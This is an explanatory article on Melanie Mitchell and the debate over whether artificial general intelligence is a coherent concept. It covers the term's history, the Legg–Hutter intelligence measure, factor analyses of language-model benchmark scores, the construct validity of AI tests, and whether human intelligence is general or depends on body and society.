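# Melanie Mitchell and the debate over whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent concept

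## What does Melanie Mitchell say about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which performs one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or recognizing speech on a phone. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build AGI, and governments mention it in policy documents. But researchers disagree about what it is, and some doubt that the term refers to anything definite. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines, described that disagreement in a short 2024 essay.

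Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico. She recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in college and pursued him as an adviser. Together they developed Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles made of letters. She published a book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, in 2019. She is easy to confuse with Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher who dismissed AGI as "just vibes and snake oil", according to Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*. Margaret Mitchell also co-wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites Melanie Mitchell's essay.

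### Where the term came from

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel adds that he learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on technology and its risks.

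The term "AGI" caught on because some researchers were unhappy with the state of their field. Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they thought it had narrowed to single tasks, above all games. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. They used "AGI" to return to the field's original ambition, although Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else's research. Goertzel liked its similarity to the "general factor" (g), the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He also saw a weakness in "general", since no real system will be good at every kind of problem.

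### The 2024 essay

Mitchell published *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* in the journal Science in March 2024. She began by noting that companies and governments were making large decisions based on what they thought AGI would bring, and that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI in a case that depended partly on whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to converse, reason or act.

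Her history starts with two forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". (*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites a 1960 book for the same prediction.) In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, one that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Neither forecast came true, and for decades the only successful systems were narrow. Both targets were very broad and included physical and social skills.

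Definitions of AGI then narrowed to "cognitive tasks", after researchers discovered that it is far easier to build a machine that wins at chess than one that folds laundry or fixes plumbing. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, describes a machine that can do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mitchell takes "most" to exclude physical work, which is plausible, though the phrase doesn't mention physical or cognitive work.

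A system could also meet one definition and not the other. If it equalled people at every cognitive task but beat them at none, it would meet Hassabis's definition but not OpenAI's. If it outperformed people at most paid work but failed at many things nobody gets paid for, it would meet only OpenAI's. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore have different kinds of machine in mind. None of this makes the concept incoherent, since scientists often revise a definition as they learn more.

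Many AI researchers think of intelligence in terms of an individual agent that optimises for a goal or reward. Mitchell cites the influential definition behind the formal Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, and a later claim that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. She herself says that current AI works this way, with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo optimising for winning and GPT-4 for predicting the next word.

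Those two cases differ more than the essay suggests. AlphaGo picks moves to win. In an LLM's basic training, as Mitchell herself explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a separate program adjusts the network's connections after each guess to make the right word more probable. Being optimised by an outside process does not show that the finished system pursues a goal of its own. The difference matters because the fears she describes are about systems that do pursue goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that converts the Earth into paper clips because someone told it to make them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagined an AI that answers a request to fix climate change by designing a virus against humanity. Some researchers also expect an AGI to rewrite its own software and so become superhuman very quickly. Mitchell reports all of these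 as other people's speculations.

Mitchell counters them with the study of human and animal minds. She writes that intelligence is a "complex integration of general and specialized capabilities", mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, and that no one can measure it on a single scale or simply increase it. In her view, people do not pursue one fixed goal. Their goals grow out of innate needs and the society around them, and greater intelligence gives them better insight into what others intend, which the paper-clip machine lacks. For similar reasons, she thinks a machine probably could not easily access the software underlying its own intelligence, much as people cannot easily re-engineer their brains.

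Mitchell supports some parts of this contrast better than others. She links to research for the claims that human thought depends on the body and on social life. For the claim about the single scale, she says only that "most cognitive scientists would agree", without citing a survey or other evidence of a consensus. She may well be right about her colleagues, but psychologists who put weight on the general factor would want to qualify the sentence, and the essay doesn't show how many of them there are. She also concedes that cognitive science, the field she contrasts with AI research, has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far humans have it.

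The argument about goals also has a gap. It is based on how humans form goals, but Bostrom's thought experiment concerns a machine built differently. Ruling out such a machine would require showing that high intelligence cannot exist without the human way of forming goals. The essay gives reasons to doubt that the machine is possible but does not show that it is impossible.

Mitchell then reviews the field's wrong predictions. Early researchers expected programs built on logic to capture the full range of human intelligence. Other scholars thought a machine would need general intelligence to beat people at chess, translate, or hold a conversation. Machines now do all three, and she counts each as a failed prediction. Chess is the clear case, but conversation is harder to judge because a chatbot that converses can also write code and summarise a book. Mitchell said in Science Friday's *‘Artificial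 General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) that ChatGPT is more general than Deep Blue or AlphaGo, though it cannot do the range of things people can. Conversation may not require general intelligence, or machines may have gained some of it along with the ability to converse, depending on how one defines general intelligence, which is still in dispute.

Sceptics have also guessed wrong. In 2021 Mitchell named carrying on a conversation as one of the hardest challenges for machines. Five years later she told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" how far training on human language and images would take AI.

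Mitchell ends the essay by asking what could replace intuition if it is such a poor guide. A science of AI could resemble the science of human intelligence, or it could resemble astrobiology, which makes predictions about life on other planets without having seen any. In the second case, it would need theories that rest on general principles. The comparison with astrobiology weakens part of her own case. If machine intelligence may be as foreign to us as extraterrestrial life, then findings about human bodies and cultures apply to it only where someone can show that they follow from such principles, and nobody has those principles yet.

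Mitchell concludes that what AGI means, and whether it is a coherent concept, are "still under debate". In her view, speculation about what AGI machines will do rests largely on intuition, and long-term scientific work on general principles, rather than lawsuits or media debates, will settle the debate. She proposes no definition, and she does not say that AGI is impossible or that the word is meaningless. The harshest line in the essay, that people should be embarrassed to use the term, is a quotation from another researcher.

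Mitchell was more critical in a Science Friday interview in January 2025, saying that she was "not fond of the term" because it is "so ill-defined", and that it had so many competing definitions that it had "almost" lost any rigorous meaning. She also doubted that humans have general intelligence at all, whereas the essay described them as having a mixture of general and specialised abilities. Still, she treats whether AGI is a coherent concept as a research question. In 2024 the Santa Fe Institute began a series of six meetings on the nature of intelligence, a notion she called "extremely fraught" in the institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024). She and the neuroscientist John Krakauer convened the third meeting in spring 2026 to examine how AI companies define AGI and whether those definitions are coherent. According to the institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens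 of natural intelligence* (2026), the participants disagreed on some points and plan to write a position paper.

Others have begun the kind of science she asked for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists cognitive abilities drawn from research on people as a starting point. It acknowledges that some of them may not matter in machines and that machines may have processes humans lack.

### The four fallacies of 2021

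Much of the essay's argument goes back to the 2021 paper, in which Mitchell asked why AI keeps swinging between "springs" of investment and "winters" of disappointment. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, during one of the winters, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She attributed the swings to four mistaken assumptions that make researchers overconfident.

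**Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** This assumption implies that success at any single task brings general intelligence nearer. People praised Deep Blue's chess, for instance, as the first step of an AI revolution. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term coined by the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey up a tree was making progress towards the moon. The 2024 essay uses the same idea when it treats chess as a test that misled people. The paper also applies it to GPT-3, an early LLM, but that example is less convincing now. Unlike any chess engine, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and its successors do many kinds of work.

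**Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed to charades, which is easy for people but far harder than Go for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so we do them well without noticing how complex they are, while deliberate reasoning is only a thin layer on top. The essay's passage about laundry and plumbing comes from this idea.

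If chess was never very hard for a machine, advanced mathematics might not be either. By July 2026, AI had solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In line with her paper, Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people regard pure mathematics as the height of intelligence, but that things people find hard are easier for machines. She left open whether success in mathematics would spread to other fields or, like Deep Blue's success in chess, would not.

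**The lure of wishful mnemonics.** The phrase "wishful mnemonics" comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked programmers for naming code "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understood. Mitchell extends it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items researchers use to score and compare AI systems. When programs beat the human score on tests with names like "reading comprehension", journalists reported in headlines that computers were getting better than people at reading. The tests covered only a limited version of the skill, and many let programs exploit statistical cues instead of using it. The essay has no direct counterpart to this discussion, but comes closest where it distinguishes the "goal" of an optimising program from a person's goals. Mitchell granted in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 036* that, of the four fallacies, this one fits the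 word "fallacy" least.

**Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell's example is a report which judged that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. "No body needed!" she comments. The essay's doubts about disembodied machines and the paper-clip scenario both start from her objection to this idea, but the tone has changed. In 2021 she wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture. In 2024 she reported that many who study biological intelligence are sceptical of such a separation.

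An earlier version of Mitchell's list had five items. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk from March 2021 in which she treated the idea of "pure" intelligence, free of any particular creature's limits and goals, as a separate mistake. She also tentatively described what intelligence does involve: a model of oneself and one's surroundings that yields predictions, the ability to affect the world, and the ability to apply a lesson from one situation to another that is similar in relevant ways.

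The 2021 paper closes by comparing AI to alchemy, in which alchemists mixed substances to see what would happen and had no theory to explain the results. In 2024, Mitchell compares theorizing about superintelligent machines to astrobiology, because both involve making predictions about something that no one has seen and that might not exist.

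## Can intelligence be measured on a single scale?

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for intelligence, seventeen years before Mitchell wrote that no one can measure it on one. They compared psychologists' definitions, looked for what most of them shared, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that phrase into a formula that gives any agent, from a chess program to a person, one number.

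### Legg and Hutter's formula

An agent here is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess is an environment, and so is a game that pays a dollar for correctly guessing how two coins will land. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
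- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They argued that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in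 many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

The formula does separate narrow ability from general ability. Deep Blue would collect a lot of reward only at chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outrank it. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, so a person might not score far above some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

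A more serious problem appears even in a toy case with only two environments. If the shortest program for the first is one bit long and the shortest program for the second is two bits long, their weights are 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.5375 | 0.3625 |
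| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.4375 | 0.425 |

A is more intelligent under the first set of weights and B under the second, though neither agent has changed. A different reference machine could swap the weights in this way, because an environment that takes one bit to describe on one machine may take two on another. The choice of machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

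In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that stops rewarding an agent as soon as it acts differently from the favoured one. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another.

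If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would rank higher whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent has this advantage over any other when all computable environments are counted. There is always some environment where the second agent does better than the first, so the conflict between A and B is normal.

Hutter had helped invent the measure, but he and Leike now called it "entirely subjective". They regarded the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and a principled way to choose a natural machine would remove that subjectivity. Markus Müller had looked for such a method in 2010 by asking how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution he needed turned out not to exist. Each reference machine gives a definite single scale, but nobody knows a reason to prefer one machine's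 scale to all the others.

### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists got the idea of a single scale from data. People's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, or differences between people's scores. They ran the same kind of analysis on LLMs, with each model as a test-taker.

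Others have done so too, with differing results. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Later work mostly points to a single factor. It includes *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer is Mitchell's colleague at the Santa Fe Institute.

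| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors and variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 65.6%, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% |

In August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* reported that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variance among leading models. The research group Epoch AI had found one large component in 2025, and a second that was only borderline significant. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models that scored high on the second component seemed to be good at acting as agents but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Epoch AI also publishes an index meant to capture the main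 factor in one number.

On this evidence, the general factor is stronger in LLMs than in people, partly because of the choice of tests and models. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence" because their tests were all in text and none measured spatial ability. Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share in his sample fell from 90% to 77%, still far above the human figure.

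Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed how open models performed on a set of reasoning tasks. When he let the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) influence the underlying abilities, his statistical model fitted better and the dominant factor disappeared. He concluded that the factor had mostly reflected size. That may be true of his sample, but size can't fully explain the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, where the correlation between the two was only 0.54, leaving about 70% of the variation in the factor unexplained.

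Krakauer also argued that the factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing systems that reason at length before answering. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to establish a trend. Several tests had also become so easy that the best models barely differed on them. Other researchers reported high figures in 2026, so there is little sign that the factor has disappeared.

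Even a very strong factor would not show that any one system's ability is a single quantity. Factor analysis describes how the members of a group differ from each other. Three models might score 30, 60 and 90 on a coding test, 20, 50 and 80 on a physics test, and 5 each on a test of counting objects in pictures. One factor would explain every difference between them, because their coding and physics scores rise together and their counting scores are the same. Yet each model is much better at coding than at counting. Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that all the models share, however severe it is.

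A shared factor also does not have to be a cause. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical g, which summarises the scores, from a psychological g, a single capacity that produces them. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would correlate even without such a capacity if each drew on many separate processes, some of which it shared with other tests. Psychologists still disagree about which account is right for people.

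Burnell and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a single cause lies behind LLMs' performance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). If both factors reflected one quantity, the same kind of training should not be associated with higher scores on one and lower scores on the other. The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted it poorly, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

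Ranking AI systems is also different from measuring how far apart they are. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal intervals like this. The intervals on Epoch's index depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Claims that AI is getting smarter exponentially, or that progress has slowed down, require equal intervals, so a reliable ranking isn't enough to support them.

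### Jagged and strange intelligence

Mitchell bases her objection in The Yale Review on the "jagged" performance of current AI, which does superbly on some problems and fails on others that look much the same to a person. Researchers at Apple, for example, added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

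Mitchell adds that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but that this is not true of AI. As a broad claim, this conflicts with the factor studies. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, well above the human figure, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Her claim still holds in a narrower form, since a high average on a test does not guarantee that a model will solve a slightly altered version of a problem it has just solved. A model could come first on every benchmark and still get the kiwi problem wrong.

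The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the idea that AI advances along a single line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Measuring this with a single number would require sorting all possible tasks into types, weighting each type, and combining the results. For any such scheme, another would be about as plausible and give a very different answer. Leike and Hutter had in effect proved a version of this for schemes based on simplicity.

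An index can be useful even if its weights are arbitrary. The decathlon's points table is a convention, but it still identifies good all-round athletes, because someone who leads in most events will lead under almost any reasonable table. This is consistent with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. LLMs' scores on different written tests are strongly correlated, so an index like Epoch's is a reasonable way to rank the models.

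Comparing an LLM with a person is much harder than comparing LLMs with each other. The model may know more law and medicine than any person and yet be unable to make sense of an ordinary room. The correlations among LLMs provide no way to weigh that knowledge against that inability. The case for a single scale is weakest here, and this is the comparison that matters for AGI, since most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person.

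Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude, contrary to some critics of AI, that if abilities come in many independent kinds, a bizarre mistake shows that a system has a blind spot but not, by itself, that it lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they aren't intelligent. Jaggedness is therefore good evidence against a single scale but much weaker evidence against generality. For the same reason, they reject a high IQ test score as proof of broad, humanlike ability.

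### What a right answer shows

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the broader ability it is meant to measure, rather than only skill at the test itself. Mitchell made it a main theme of a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because they are poor at predicting what systems can do in the real world. She proposes six principles for better testing, taken from research on babies and animals. Several concern construct validity: researchers should think of other ways a system could get the right answer and run control experiments to rule them out, vary the test items, and find out how the system solves them.

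Mitchell's model of a good control experiment is the psychologist Oscar Pfungst's study of Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in 1904 for tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. A scientific panel declared the horse's abilities genuine. Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop, so the test had measured his skill at reading faces rather than at arithmetic.

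GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on analogy puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The original puzzles had evidently not measured a general ability to make analogies, at least in those models.

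In 2025 Mitchell's group studied how AI models solve puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each ARC puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on a version of ARC. The group gave o3 and two other reasoning models ConceptARC, a simpler set in which each puzzle tests one basic concept, such as inside and outside, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other 30% or so, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept.

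This is good evidence that accuracy alone overstated how often those models had grasped the intended idea, but weaker evidence that they were reasoning badly. A rule that fits all the examples is a legitimate solution even if the puzzle's designer had another in mind. The models also received the grids as arrays of digits, which may suggest different patterns from colours. Finally, the rule that a model or a person states may differ from the one they used.

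Results from 2026 weaken some of Mitchell's claims. In her talk she quoted other researchers' warning against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI has since solved the unit distance problem and other problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Solutions to open problems can't have been in the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. In mathematics, at least, high test scores did indicate real research ability, contrary to her general view that benchmarks rarely predict performance outside the test. The results don't weaken her point about jaggedness, since a system that proves new theorems and still fails at some school arithmetic is more jagged than one that can do neither.

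The evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series, is more mixed. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Either figure makes it hard to maintain that LLMs cannot do abstract reasoning of this kind. The adapted setup may have supplied part of the ability, or it may only have removed an obstacle, as large print does for a reader with poor eyesight. The scores alone don't show which, or whether the model found the rules that the designers intended. Her group's result about o3 concerned the model's rules rather than its accuracy, which was already high, so a higher score does not overturn it. To find out whether the result also holds for the newer model, researchers would have to ask it for its rules as well as its answers.

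## Is human intelligence general, and does it depend on a body and a society?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person, which assumes that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, rejected that assumption on a podcast in December 2025. He said there is "no such thing as general intelligence" because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He and three co-authors later made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal.

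### Are people specialists?

People call human intelligence general in two senses. An educated adult can plan, move about, think abstractly and do many other kinds of thing. People can also train for almost any speciality, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both senses are circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it. In their view, evolution shaped our abilities for survival, and we do badly at tasks outside the range it prepared us for. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is much weaker than programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

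The example shows a limit on how well people play chess, but generality is about how many things someone can learn to do. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist does but treats a wider range of illnesses.

The paper also sets three requirements for a useful definition of AGI. The goal must be achievable, a definition that claims generality must be general, and researchers must be able to measure progress. Legg–Hutter intelligence fails the first requirement, the co-authors argue, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. Demis Hassabis's definition fails the second because it covers only what humans can do, and that range isn't general. OpenAI's fails the third because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

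They think even a machine that could do everything people can would be the wrong goal, because that goal leaves out useful tasks that no person can do. Pursuing it would also spread limited resources too thinly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well because its designers concentrated on one task. A system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict those shapes less well, unless it contained a specialised part for each job.

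They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

The objection about consistency is largely an objection to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, because a mistaken idea of generality leads researchers to copy humans. That is a reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that the old one contradicts itself. Their case against true generality relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm beats another on average across all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, so the theorem leaves room for a system that is good at a very wide range of the problems people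 actually have.

SAI also has some of the faults they find in AGI. It covers every task humans can do, so it is at least as broad as the human-centred definitions they reject, and it also demands superhuman performance. They don't specify which other tasks count as useful. One system may learn languages faster while another learns games faster, so an overall learning speed depends on how much weight each task gets, as a Legg–Hutter score does. SAI does shift the emphasis from what a system can already do to how quickly it can learn, as François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence did.

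Hassabis had answered LeCun on X in December, soon after the podcast. He wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The Legg–Hutter formula measures universal intelligence. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant a system that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted human brains and today's large AI models as approximately general, comparing them to Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

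Goldfeder and colleagues responded that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side's theoretical argument settles much. The ability to run any program can't be what makes a mind general, because an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, even without AI software. Humans can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems, but nearly all the rest are patternless ones that nobody would want to solve, so failing at them is no great defect. The remaining question is how wide a range of useful things a mind can learn, which is a matter of degree. On that question, Hassabis's remark about the 747 is better evidence than his remark about Turing machines, since evolution can't have prepared anyone for aircraft design.

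The two men disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that both doubted LLMs would lead to human-level intelligence. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI.

### Does human generality come from society?

No single person could design and build a 747 from nothing. Mitchell made a similar point in March 2026 when Benjamin Riley asked her about LeCun's paper. In Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she agrees with LeCun that in many cases people "aren't that general". She believes whatever generality they have comes more from their "social embedding" than from their individual intelligence.

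Her 2024 essay links to a well-known study, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which compared two explanations of why humans have mental skills that other apes lack. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, children who haven't started school should be well ahead on social tasks but roughly level on physical ones.

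The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

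| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding what someone intended | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The averages fit the second explanation closely, but they depend on the mix of tasks. Each participant tried the stick task only once, and the chimpanzees did far better at it than the children. Without it, the children would be about five points ahead on the physical tasks. Without the task of learning by watching, which had only three trials, their lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks would fall from 38 points to 20. The social gap would still be much larger than the physical one, but the contrast would be less clean than in the full averages, where children and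 chimpanzees scored 68–68 on the physical tasks and 74–36 on the social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, that humans may be special in grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would fit the children's better scores than both ape species on the three tasks that involved judging causes without handling a tool. Humans also designed and gave all the tests, which could have favoured the children. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between apes tested with a human and apes tested with another ape.

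The study is a first step toward supporting Mitchell's claim. Toddlers are unusually good at learning from others, which could explain how they later acquire such a wide range of skills, but the researchers did not follow the children long enough to find out. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but they had no way to test this. Society is also not enough by itself, since the apes had grown up in close contact with the humans who fed and cared for them and still did not have the children's social skills. Human generality seems to need both a rich culture and an individual who can learn from it, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

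The claim also may not count against AGI. If people owe their generality to what others have already worked out, an LLM has access to an enormous written record of that work. In the Yale Review, Mitchell describes a view of LLMs as "cultural and social technologies", comparable to writing or the library. A library gives people access to knowledge without learning anything itself. Knowing where human generality comes from doesn't settle whether a particular AI system can learn from the written record and add to it, as a person does.

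### Is a body necessary?

Some researchers hold that nothing can be intelligent without a body. Mitchell told Riley that she is "agnostic" about that claim, but that embodiment "certainly makes learning more efficient".

If general intelligence requires a body, a disembodied AGI is impossible. If a body only makes intelligence easier to acquire, a machine without one might compensate with more data. LLMs do need a lot of data. A person would take about 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Physical tasks require some kind of body whether or not thinking does. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

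Mitchell emphasised the body more in the Yale Review in June 2026. She argued that training on language alone won't suffice because people learn in an entirely different way. They seek out information, intervene in the world and, "perhaps most important", have bodies, a sense of self and others, and a deep concern about the consequences of their actions. She again criticised the belief that intelligence can be separated from "bodies, emotions, and caring".

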